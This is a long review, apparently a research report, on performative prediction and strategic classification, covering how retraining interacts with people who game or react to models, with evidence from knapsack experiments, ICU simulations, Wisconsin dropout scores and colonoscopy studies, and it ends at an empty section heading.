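Cai and colleagues assume that the policy-dependent disturbances are independent across steps. An operator who has just overridden the controller may well be more likely to do so again, which would violate that assumption. Their experiments concern stock investment, not physical infrastructure.

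### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo proved that a random mixture of predictive models can be stable however people react. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a mixture of policies can also be locally stable however the environment reacts, but that global stability is sometimes impossible, even for mixtures. A mixture is locally stable if no small adjustment would have raised the average value. It is globally stable if no single policy would have had a higher average value in the environments that the mixture produced.

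The proof uses a chain of steps that a system must get through to earn any reward. Mandal generated this example with the AI model Fable 5. Suppose the chain has ten steps, each with two possible actions. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 fails 20% of the time. In environment B, the risks are reversed. After each deployment, the environment becomes whichever version the deployed policy handles worse.

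The best policy chooses each action half the time. It fails 10% of the time at each step, so it completes the chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A mixture of two policies, each leaning very slightly toward a different action, encounters both environments equally often. Changing the choice at any one step gains almost nothing, since each action is safe half the time. The mixture is therefore locally stable, or arbitrarily close to it.

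A policy that always chooses action 1 looks much better on the same data. It completes the chain every time in environment A and 11% of the time in environment B, for an average of 55%, compared with the mixture's 35%. Engineers would have good reason to deploy it. The environment would then become B, and the success rate would fall to 11%. For every possible mixture, some other policy looks better by at least as wide a margin, so no mixture is globally stable.

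The difficulty comes from the transitions. Mandal's method compares actions separately in each state and adds up the differences, weighted by how often a rival policy would reach each state. If only rewards change, those weights stay the same in every environment, and good performance in each state adds up to good performance overall. When transitions change, the weights change too. The policy that always chooses action 1 reaches the later steps far more often in environment A, where its choices are safe. Its advantages therefore compound along the chain, which can't be detected by checking one step at a time.

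Mandal therefore limits how much the transitions can vary, but not how the rewards react. For every policy, the probabilities of the next state must stay within a total difference of εP from some fixed reference. They can jump abruptly within that range, so the condition allows operators who all step in at the same threshold, as long as stepping in changes those probabilities only a little, though many overrides are meant to change them a lot.

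Even within a small range, the result guarantees global stability only up to a margin. With a discount factor of 0.9 and εP at 0.1, the bound on the remaining gap is 90, although no policy can earn a total reward above 10. The bound is informative only when εP is below about 0.011. Some margin is unavoidable if engineers learn about an environment only by running policies in it. For any fixed number of trial runs, Mandal constructs a case with so many possible actions that the expected gap is at least 0.11 at the same settings. The results also require the environment to stay fixed while engineers collect data on each policy, and Mandal leaves gradual adaptation as an open problem.

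The same obstacle also appears when the environment does not react. In another of Mandal's examples, the rules of the game are fixed and a second player chooses which action is safe. The players can reach a mixture in which neither gains from a small adjustment, but the first player would gain by changing its whole policy.

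## Who steers whom when operators and the model both learn?

In strategic classification, people change a model's inputs to get a better result. People may also learn how the engineers retrain the model, and act now to change later versions of it.

### Changing the record at a cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can alter their features before the Jury applies the rule. In the paper's example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do at school, but if schools based admissions on it, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

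The Contestant, here a household applying to a school, gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so it will pay any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. Suppose each extra book costs 0.04 and the school wants only households that already own more than 100 books. If it demands 100, every household with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it demands 150, households with more than 100 will buy enough to qualify, and no others will. The school then classifies every household correctly, but some qualified households have to buy as many as 49 books just to be accepted.

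The Jury leads in this game, and the raised cutoff is its performatively optimal choice. Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples if the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the value of the old one, as with books. For costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also warn against relying on secrecy, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Operators see a tool's output on every shift, so they have plenty of past decisions from which to infer its rule.

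A cutoff affects only people who are close enough to reach it. If people care about the score itself, everyone has a reason to move, as in the credit simulator of Perdomo and colleagues. Let x be one feature of an applicant's record, x' its altered value and θ the weight that the model gives it when predicting default. The applicant wants a low prediction, so the benefit of reporting x' is −θx'. The cost of the change is (x' − x)²/(2ε), and the applicant chooses x' to maximize the difference:

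−θx' − (x' − x)²/(2ε)

The slope of this expression with respect to x' is −θ − (x' − x)/ε. Setting it to zero gives the best response used in the simulator:

x' = x − εθ

With a weight of 0.5 and ε = 1, lowering the feature by 0.5 gives a benefit of 0.25 and a cost of 0.125. Lowering it by 1 would make the benefit and the cost both 0.5. The ε in the cost is also the sensitivity in the convergence theorem, because changing the weight by 0.1 moves everyone's feature by 0.1ε. So when records are easier to alter, it is harder to guarantee that retraining will settle.

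The formula assumes that people know the weights and respond to them exactly. Podimata's survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that people seldom have full information about the rule used to judge them. It also describes a finding by Jagadeesan and colleagues that standard methods for strategic classification are brittle when people deviate from exact best responses.

### Gaming and real improvement

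The simulated applicants' changes never affected whether they defaulted, but in reality some changes do. Podimata distinguishes features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Paying off debt is improvement because it makes a borrower more creditworthy, while opening extra credit cards to raise a score is gaming because it changes the borrower's record but not their creditworthiness.

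In a control room, a shorter alarm acknowledgment time can reflect faster work or only a change in logging. Suppose a model uses acknowledgment times to predict how many faults will escalate, and management uses the predictions to judge each shift. In the original data, each extra minute of delay went with one more escalation per 100 faults, because operators acknowledged an alarm when they started work on it. One operator now acknowledges alarms in bulk to clear the queue, which takes five minutes off the logged time. The predicted escalation rate falls by five per 100, but the true rate stays the same. Another operator starts work on each fault five minutes earlier, and both rates fall. The two operators log the same acknowledgment times, so engineers can tell them apart only by checking how many faults escalated.

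Retraining may not remove the reward for gaming. If every operator takes five minutes off the logged time without acting any sooner, the refitted model has a baseline that is five escalations higher and the same weight on each minute. Its predictions are accurate again, but an operator who went back to honest logging would look worse than before. If only some operators do it, the logged time becomes less predictive and its weight shrinks, which reduces the reward for gaming but also for acting early.

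Cutoffs make gaming especially tempting for people who have nearly met them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who choose among doing nothing, manipulating their features with little effort but an uncertain result, and improving with more effort. In every type of equilibrium it identifies, people close to the cutoff choose manipulation. If improvement takes enough effort, nobody chooses it. If operators had to acknowledge 95% of alarms within ten minutes, gaming would therefore be most likely on shifts about to narrowly miss the target.

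Engineers can try to design a model that rewards only improvement. Podimata reports a 2020 result by Miller, Milli and Hardt that designing such a model is equivalent to working out which features cause the outcome. In this example, the engineers would need to know whether earlier acknowledgment prevents escalation, which they could not learn from the original log.

### Why the slower side can lead

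In the admissions game, the Jury moves first by assumption. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how quickly each side adapts. In one of their examples, an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, so the filter has adjusted to the new emails long before the spammers count the week's clicks. The spammers therefore do best by choosing emails that lead to a favorable filter, which makes them the leaders. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers adjust fully to it before it changes, so the provider can choose a filter with their reaction in mind.

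Zrnic and colleagues prove that, when one side updates much faster than the other, learning can converge to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. They assume only that people's average regret approaches zero, not that people calculate an exact best response. But they treat everyone affected as a single player with one combined action.

Leading takes more than updating slowly, however. In their analysis, slow engineers deploy randomly altered versions of the model, wait for people to adjust to each one, and use the resulting losses to decide how to change the model. Engineers who simply refit the model once a year are still only retraining, so they may settle on a stable model that is worse than the one they would choose as leaders.

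### When both sides prefer that people lead

A linear regression example from Zrnic and colleagues could describe a staffing tool. Suppose the tool predicts each shift's demand from the activity that operators log, and management sends more staff to shifts with high predictions. Demand and logged activity are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Before anyone games the tool, demand equals logged activity plus random noise. Operators can pad the log by up to 2 standard deviations, for instance by splitting one job into several entries.

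The prediction is θ times the logged activity. If everyone pads by μ, the best-fitting weight is:

θ = 1/(1 + μ²)

The weight falls as padding rises because padded entries carry no information about demand. The operators' gain is the average increase in the prediction, μθ = μ/(1 + μ²).

Operators who respond to the deployed model pad by the maximum of 2, because more padding always raises the current prediction. Knowing this, the engineers choose a weight of 0.2. If the engineers instead refit immediately after any change in the operators' behavior, the operators do best to pad by only 1, which keeps the weight at 0.5.

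| Who leads | Padding | Weight | Operators' gain | Model's loss, excluding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Operators | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when the operators lead. The weight of 0.2 is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, since it is the best fit to a padding of 2. The performative optimum is therefore the best available model only as long as people just react to whichever model is deployed.

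The example works only if the tool has no adjustable baseline. If it had one, refitting would subtract the average padding, and operators would gain nothing by all padding equally.

The logistic-regression case avoids this problem because the outcome is yes or no and only people whose true outcome is "no" alter their features, so a baseline can't cancel the change for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when people lead, and in some cases both are strictly better off.

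The engineers benefit from following because, for any fixed model, the change that most raises the "no" group's predicted probabilities also most damages the model's accuracy. Engineers who lead must therefore expect people to respond to whichever model they choose with the change that damages its accuracy most. If they follow, people's change is already fixed, and the engineers can fit the model to it. People can't lose by leading, because they could still make the change they would have made as followers, and the engineers' best fit to it would be the same model.

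In simulations with 100 data points, having people lead clearly benefited both sides when people could move their feature by 2 and either 10% or 50% of the true outcomes were "yes". The advantage vanished when 90% were "yes" or when people could move their feature by only 1.

Fast retraining can hurt the side that retrains. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that the faster institutions readapt to their users, the more likely the institutions are to end up with the outcome they like least. Its model is simpler in that neither a user's standing nor the institution's threshold varies continuously. The two results are compatible because whether following is an advantage depends on what each side wants.

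### Drivers who logged off together

In Zrnic and colleagues' main real-world example, Uber drivers moved first and the company's pricing algorithm reacted. The algorithm raises fares in an area when few drivers are available there. Some drivers agreed to log off at the same time, waited for fares to rise, and then logged back on.

The evidence comes from research by Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and colleagues. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) describes how drivers regain autonomy from the system that manages them by guessing, resisting, switching and gaming. According to the Washington Examiner's *Disrupting the Disruptors*, the researchers interviewed drivers in New York and London and read more than 1,000 posts on a drivers' forum. In one post, a driver told others to "stay logged off until surge". A University of Warwick press release describes the same tactic of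 mass switch-offs and also reports that drivers found ways to avoid shared rides they didn't want. Interviews and forum posts can show that drivers used the tactic, but they are weak evidence of how often it worked or how much money it made.

The drivers also exploited a delay by collecting the higher fare before the algorithm lowered it again. In the staffing example, suppose the engineers refit the tool once after each round of shifts. Operators log honestly for one round, which raises the weight to 1, and then pad by 2 in the next, for a gain of 2. The refit then cuts the weight to 0.2, so they log honestly again and gain nothing that round. Their average gain is 1 per round, twice what they get from steady padding of 1. The model's average loss, excluding noise, rises from 0.25 under steady padding to 1.16. Operators who anticipate retraining can therefore make the model much worse if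 it reacts quickly but not immediately.

### People against a machine that adapts

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, used a controlled game to test whether a machine's speed changes who leads. They ran three online experiments, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a cursor left or right to choose a number, h, between −1 and 1. Their only instruction was to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height showed their cost, which depended on h and on a number, m, that the machine chose and participants could not see.

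The machine had a different cost, ½m² + h² − hm. For any h, this is lowest when m equals h, so the machine's best reply was to copy the person. The person's best reply to a fixed m was m/3 − 2/15. Both conditions hold when h and m are −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. But a person who can count on the machine to copy them does best at +0.2, the equilibrium in which the human leads. The person's cost, calculated from the cost functions, is 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.080 at the human-led one, while the machine's cost is 0.02 at both.

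In the first experiment, the machine moved a fixed fraction of the way from m to h at each update. The researchers tested seven fractions: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each participant played two 40-second trials at each fraction, in random order. As the fraction increased, people's typical choices moved from the Nash point to the human-led one. At 0, their choices differed significantly from the human-led point but not from the Nash point, and at 1 the reverse was true.

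The result at the slow end follows partly from the design, because at a rate of 0 the machine held m at −0.2 throughout. A person who found the best reply to that value would have ended at the Nash point. The result at the fast end is more informative, because people found the advantage of leading without ever seeing m. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if people had adjusted h by following the slope of their cost with m held fixed, the machine's speed would not have changed where the game could settle. People apparently judged their choices by the cost after the machine had reacted.

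The information on the screen also affects people's choices. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the first experiment with two-dimensional choices and 30 people per version, and found the same shift as the machine adapted faster. When they showed a different group a small map of the costs around the cursor, calculated as if the machine would stay where it was, choices moved back toward the Nash point. A control-room display that showed operators the consequences of each action under the current model might similarly encourage them to react to that model and ignore how it would be retrained.

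### A machine that adjusts its policy

In the other two experiments, the machine's policy set m as a function of h, and the machine changed that policy between trials. People had 20 seconds in each trial to adapt to the current policy, so the machine now adapted more slowly than they did.

The second experiment shows that a slow machine does not automatically benefit. The machine varied its policy slightly between paired trials to estimate how people responded to m, then adopted the best policy for that estimate. People responded differently to the new policy, so the machine had to estimate again. Over ten rounds, this process shifted the game toward an outcome that was better for the person and worse for the machine. At the predicted endpoint, the person's cost is about 0.060 and the machine's about 0.043. The shift was statistically significant in the policies but not in the actions.

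In the third experiment, the machine measured results directly. It set m to L times h, tried two nearby values of L in paired trials, and moved L in the direction that reduced its own cost. Over ten rounds, people's choices moved from the human-led point toward 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. By the end, the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, although L still differed significantly from its predicted final value.

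People were responding optimally even as the machine steered them. With L = 1, their best choice of h was +0.2. The theory predicts that L falls to 5/11, which makes their best choice 0. At that point, raising h slightly adds 2/15 per unit to the person's cost directly, but the resulting rise in m saves 22/75 × 5/11, which is also 2/15. The two effects cancel, so any move away from 0 raises the cost and makes the bar taller. The person's cost at 0 is 0.096, higher than the 0.080 they had when they led, but no other choice of h would reduce it under that policy.

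The machine did this without a model of what people wanted. Engineers could do something similar by accident if they tuned how readily an automatic controller yields to an operator's override and kept the setting that scored best on their own measure. Operators might adapt sensibly to every setting and still end up where that measure was highest, with a heavier workload or less ability to intervene. This extrapolates from a cursor game that lasted less than 15 minutes, in which each person had a single cost that was always visible.

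### Whether operators would lead

None of these studies involved control-room operators, whose goals differ from the participants'. Operators may want to limit their workload, keep trains or power moving, and avoid blame, and these goals can conflict. In the best-response formula, the model's weight θ stands for what a person gains by changing a feature. If an operator actually gains w instead, the response is x − εw. If management penalizes unacknowledged alarms whatever the tool predicts, w doesn't depend on θ, and operators clear the queue in bulk under every version of the tool. The log is misleading, but retraining on it doesn't change the operators' behavior.

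Feedback arises when the tool changes what operators stand to gain or lose. If operators face an inquiry for wrongly overriding a recommendation but not for following a wrong one, agreeing may be their best response even when they doubt the tool. A more authoritative tool could widen that difference in blame. Their agreement would then enter the log as evidence that the recommendations were right.

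Leading also requires operators to act together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model of collective action in which a fraction of the population follows a common strategy and the engineers train on everyone's data. The larger the fraction, the more influence the group has over the trained model. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites research on practical obstacles, such as the need to teach people how to engage with a platform to achieve a specific goal. A team of 20 operators who meet at every shift change should find it easier to coordinate than thousands of drivers would.

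Operators who coordinate would still have individual reasons to break their agreement. In the staffing example, suppose 20 operators with equal numbers of shifts agree to pad by 1, which gives each a gain of 0.5. If one of them pads by 2, the weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.465, and that operator's gain rises to 0.93. If everyone does the same, the weight falls to 0.2 and each gains 0.4. Unless the agreement holds, the operators end up where they would be if they only reacted to the tool. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the population as one player.

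Operators have a longer-term interest than someone who applies for a single loan. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies people who interact repeatedly and accept a worse result now for a better one later. *Deep mechanism design* warns that people who know their behavior will be used in training may try to sway the resulting policy. An operator who expects to use the same tool for years has a reason to try this, perhaps by overriding a sound recommendation so that the next version makes it less often.

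Operators whose habits change over weeks or months are in the leader's position only if the model responds faster than they do, and nightly retraining doesn't guarantee that. If each refit gives equal weight to the past year's records, a habit that operators adopt today makes up less than 0.3% of the data tomorrow and about 8% after a month. The operators could adapt to the tool several times before it had fully adapted to them. The model would then be the slower side and hold the leader's position, but engineers who only refit it would not be using that position to lead. With a one-week training window, the model retrained nightly could catch up with a new habit in seven days.

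Even then, operators would have to notice the connection. Uber drivers knew what they wanted the algorithm to do and could watch the fare rise. Operators may see only that some alarms score slightly lower than last month, which could equally be due to weather or new equipment. Engineers could test whether operators respond to the retraining itself by giving similar control rooms the same tool with different training windows. If operators behaved differently between rooms before the models diverged, they would be responding to how the tool learns as well as to what it currently predicts.

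## What has been measured when human decisions become training data?

In the cursor games of Chasnov and colleagues, the machine adapted by reducing a loss that the researchers had specified. Deployed models more often learn from records of people's decisions, on the assumption that those decisions were correct. Researchers have measured parts of this loop in a puzzle experiment, hospitals and schools.

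### From the quality of advice to the quality of decisions

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) consider a healthcare company whose model suggests diagnoses to doctors. Establishing each patient's true condition would cost too much, so the company trains the next version on the diagnoses doctors record. The model can change the recorded diagnosis without changing the patient's condition.

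A curve can describe the loop. The horizontal axis is the quality of the model's advice, judged against the truth, and the vertical axis is the average quality of the decisions people make with that advice. If the company imitates those decisions perfectly, its next model will be exactly as good as they were. On the graph, going up from the current model's quality to the curve, then across to the 45-degree line, where both axes have the same value, gives the next model's quality.

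Stable points lie where the curve meets the 45-degree line. There, people neither improve nor worsen the advice on average, so the next model is as good as the current one. Where the curve is above the line, people improve on the advice and each model is better than the last, and where it is below, they make the advice worse and each model is worse than the last. As in Grunberg and Modigliani's argument about forecasts, a continuous curve must meet the line at least once. If it meets the line more than once, the first model can determine where the process ends.

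Suppose people given advice of quality x, in percent, make decisions of quality 0.8x + 10. A model that starts at 90% leads to decisions at 82%. The next versions, each trained on the decisions the previous one led to, lead to 75.6% and 70.5%, and quality keeps falling toward a stable point at 50%. The difference between the advice and the decisions shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 and then 5.1. It would also shrink if the model were improving toward a stable point. A company that could see only how closely its model matched its doctors might therefore mistake the decline for improvement. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the company would have to measure the truth to distinguish decline from improvement.

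### The knapsack experiment

To draw part of a real curve, the researchers needed a task that is hard for people but has a known best answer. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks items, each with a weight and a value, to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Participants had three minutes to solve each 18-item problem. Their score was the value they packed as a percentage of the best possible value. Packing items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

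The study recruited people in the UK through an online platform, and 1,408 completed ten problems each. The researchers excluded 119 for reloading the page or using the back button, leaving 1,289. In one set of groups, bonuses differed and nobody received advice. In another set, every group had the same bonus. One of these groups had no advice, and six others each saw suggestions from a different model. The models' average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

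Bonuses had no detectable effect on scores. Participants averaged 89.7% without a bonus and between 88.6% and 90% when they earned 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. The researchers tested different bonuses only on people working without advice, so they had to assume that bonuses would have no greater effect on people who received it.

The quality of the advice made a modest difference. People who saw the weakest model's suggestions scored 89.4%, and those who saw the strongest model's scored 92.6%, a gain of about 3 points from advice that was 20 points more accurate. The group without advice scored 90.9%, so the weakest model may have done slight harm, though the difference was not statistically significant. Advice that was 88% accurate raised people's scores by about 1.5 points in an analysis that adjusted for time spent, even though people were more accurate than that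 on their own. This could happen if the model did well on some of the problems that people found hard.

All six points lie above the 45-degree line, but the last is so close that its half-point improvement could be chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore put the stable point at about 92%. A straight line through the lowest and highest results gives a rough estimate of how quickly retraining would get there. Along this line, decisions improve by only 0.16 points for each point of better advice, so each round would close about 84% of the remaining gap. Starting from the weakest model, the next three would score 89.4%, 92.2% and 92.6%, approaching 92.7%.

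Because the curve is so flat, the starting model has almost no effect on the stable point, but people's own ability matters a great deal. The curve is drawn for a fixed level of skill. If skill declined enough to lower the whole curve by 5 points, the stable point would fall by almost 6, because worse decisions would also produce worse advice.

People sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's, even though the screen showed the values of both. If everyone had submitted the better of the two, the curve and the stable point would both have been higher. The loss from ignoring good advice grew as the models improved. A program could choose the better knapsack solution automatically by adding up the values, but a hospital has no such total for comparing two diagnoses.

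### What the knapsack study leaves out

The researchers inferred the loop from separate groups without running it. They trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than the participants' solutions, because training each model on the previous group's work would have required running the groups one after another. They later checked that models trained on the participants' solutions would have varied widely in quality, over a range that included the quality of the six models they had used.

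Two models with the same average score can make different mistakes. A model that copies people may repeat the errors that other people find hardest to notice, so people might correct it less often than they corrected the models in the study. Sühr and colleagues allow for this by defining the curve to depend on the model as well as its quality, but their experiment could not test it.

The assumption of perfect imitation matters less here. Suppose each new model scored 2 points lower than the decisions it learned from. Under the straight-line approximation, the model would settle at 90.3% instead of 92.7%, but people using it would still score 92.3% because they would correct most of the extra errors. With a steeper curve, their score would fall further.

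The result also depends on how quality is measured. When Sühr and colleagues plotted the share of problems that people solved perfectly (about 20% without advice), the curve stayed above the 45-degree line at all six levels of advice, so the experiment showed no stable point for this measure.

### Clinical models retrained after clinicians act

Hospital data raise a different problem, because a prediction can change what happens to the patient as well as what the clinician records. Akhil Vaid and colleagues gave an early demonstration in a 2023 simulation, using data from 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems (HealthDay, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, 2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care (I.M. Matters, 2023).

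The simulation covered three situations, for which ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

- A mortality model that the researchers retrained once after use lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged.
- A new mortality model, created after a kidney-injury model had been in use, lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
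- When the two models were in use at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The last two results show that feedback can pass from one model to another through the clinicians and patients they share. Keeping a mortality model unchanged would therefore not fully protect it from feedback if the hospital introduced other models.

Vaid and colleagues studied both links of the loop by retraining a model on data that its own use had altered. But they simulated the clinicians' response, and the loss they reported came after a single retraining, so the result doesn't show how strongly real clinicians react or whether the model would stabilize with further retraining.

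A more recent simulation shows why a hospital might retrain a model that is still working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) started with a published model and real patient records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, the researchers changed the record to "treated" with a chosen probability. If that patient later had a bad outcome, they erased the outcome with another chosen probability, as if the treatment had worked. They then scored the same model against the revised records.

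Suppose a model flags 100 untreated patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate. If clinicians treat 80% of those flagged and the treatment works half the time, it prevents 24 of the 60 cases. The log then contains 36 correct warnings instead of 60, although the model has identified the same patients. In the simulation, measured accuracy fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective. The researchers warn that a hospital could update or abandon an effective model because of this drop. They simulated clinicians' response to the warnings and its effect on the log, but not the retraining that might follow.

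Retraining can help when the data change for other reasons. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts from emergency triage data whether a patient will be admitted. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model ranked a patient who was admitted above one who was not 87.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.3% when it was retrained every six months and 89.2% when it was retrained every three.

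This study covers repeated retraining but not how people react to predictions, because it replayed past records and its predictions did not guide care. Together with the other simulations, it suggests that falling accuracy alone is a poor reason to retrain, since accuracy may be falling because of drift or because clinicians are preventing the predicted outcomes.

Evidence from live systems is harder to find. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that most studies of changes in model performance used registries or research datasets rather than models running in clinics. A study of a live model would also need to record whether clinicians acted on each prediction.

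### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's early-warning system was in use long enough for researchers to study its effects on real outcomes. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a dropout risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools received no firm guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded.

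Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, analyzed nearly a decade of data and models from the system. Comparing students just above and just below the cutoff between risk categories is one way to estimate the effect of the scores. These students have almost the same predicted risk, so a sharp difference in their graduation rates would probably come from how schools responded to the category.

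The jump in graduation that Farina and Perdomo cite, which favors students just on the high-risk side of the cutoff, comes from this study. The study makes a weaker claim about the cause. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the study can't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. The jump therefore makes reactions to a cutoff plausible, but it is a less reliable measure of their strength.

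Even a small jump could make retraining alternate, as with the overload forecasts, though only for some students. Suppose schools help everyone whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%, and the help adds 5 percentage points. A group with a 78% chance without help gets help and graduates at a rate of 83%. A model refitted to that result predicts 83% for similar students, so they get no help and graduate at a rate of 78%. The next refit predicts 78%, and help resumes. This cycle would affect any group whose chance without help is at least 75% but below 80%. If the help added only 1 point, the cycle would affect only those between 79% and 80%.

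The study did not test whether this happened, because it concerns the reaction to predictions and not retraining.

In their Wisconsin study, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using information about students' schools and districts, even if individual predictions were highly accurate. They attribute this to the inequality that drives dropout. Their argument matters for retraining because engineers can check a model's accuracy on the latest records, but that accuracy does not show how much the predictions add to people's decisions.

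A successful trial in a few places can also mislead about how a system will perform more widely. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change the sample they learn from, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper derives limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. In its example, job centers offer training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and the training helps them find work. The records are real, but the researchers did not run the retraining loop in job centers.

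### Unaided detection after exposure to AI

The school and hospital examples concern how people act on a prediction, but using a model may also change their ability to do the task unaided. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centers in Poland. In late 2021, the centers introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

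The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the system arrived with those from three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

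The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study did not randomize doctors' exposure to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the records don't show. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which could strongly affect detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

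If the fall was real, it also affects how hospitals should judge the tool. In the second period, examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was 2.9 points above the rate for unaided examinations in that period but 3.1 points below the unaided rate before the system arrived. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Comparing days with and without a tool can overstate its benefit if using it has made people worse at working without it.

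Two other studies did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterward. Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly between the first and last periods, adjusting for differences between patients where needed.

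Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of attention or skill might have been temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on a system that did not improve their results.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, however. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a center that installed AI in half its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched colonoscopies, unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve even in unaided examinations. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East*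 (2026), they caution that studies of the question differ too much in length, participants and methods to support firm conclusions.

All three studies measure how people react to a model, and none examines retraining on the results. If the Polish figures do reflect lost skill, retraining on such records could teach a model the doctors' mistakes. Assuming adenomas were equally common in both periods, doctors working unaided would have missed them in about 60 more patients per 1,000. The records would list those patients as clear, an error like counting unopened alarms as harmless.

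### How much of the loop has been measured

The table separates evidence about people's reaction from evidence about retraining.

| Study | People's reaction | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, knapsack problems | Measured for six fixed models | Assumed to copy people perfectly |
| Vaid and colleagues, intensive care | Simulated | One retraining in the reported result |
| *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* | Simulated | None |
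| *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* | None | Every three or six months over six years |
| Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, Wisconsin schools | Estimated from real outcomes | Effect not measured |
| Budzyń, Pedersen and Okumura, colonoscopy | Measured in unaided work | None |

None of these studies measures the full loop over several rounds, in which real people react to each model and the next model learns from their decisions. The stable point of 92% is therefore a prediction from one round of human data. The convergence theorems may hold under their assumptions, but these studies don't establish whether any workplace meets those assumptions.

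The knapsack task would be a practical way to test the loop. Researchers could train a model on solutions from people working alone, give its advice to a second group, train the next model on that group's solutions, and so on. With about 190 people per round, as in the larger advice groups, five rounds would take about 950 participants, fewer than the original study had. To measure how much of any change came from retraining, researchers could run a parallel series of groups that received advice from the first model in every round. If the same people returned each round and solved some problems unaided, researchers could also see whether their own skill was changing.

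## What do these equilibria mean when the people reacting are infrastructure operators?

Researchers have measured parts of the retraining loop in hospitals and schools, but they have much less evidence from control rooms. A small model with assumed numbers can show what a stable point might mean there and what researchers would have to measure to find out.

### A control room with assumed numbers

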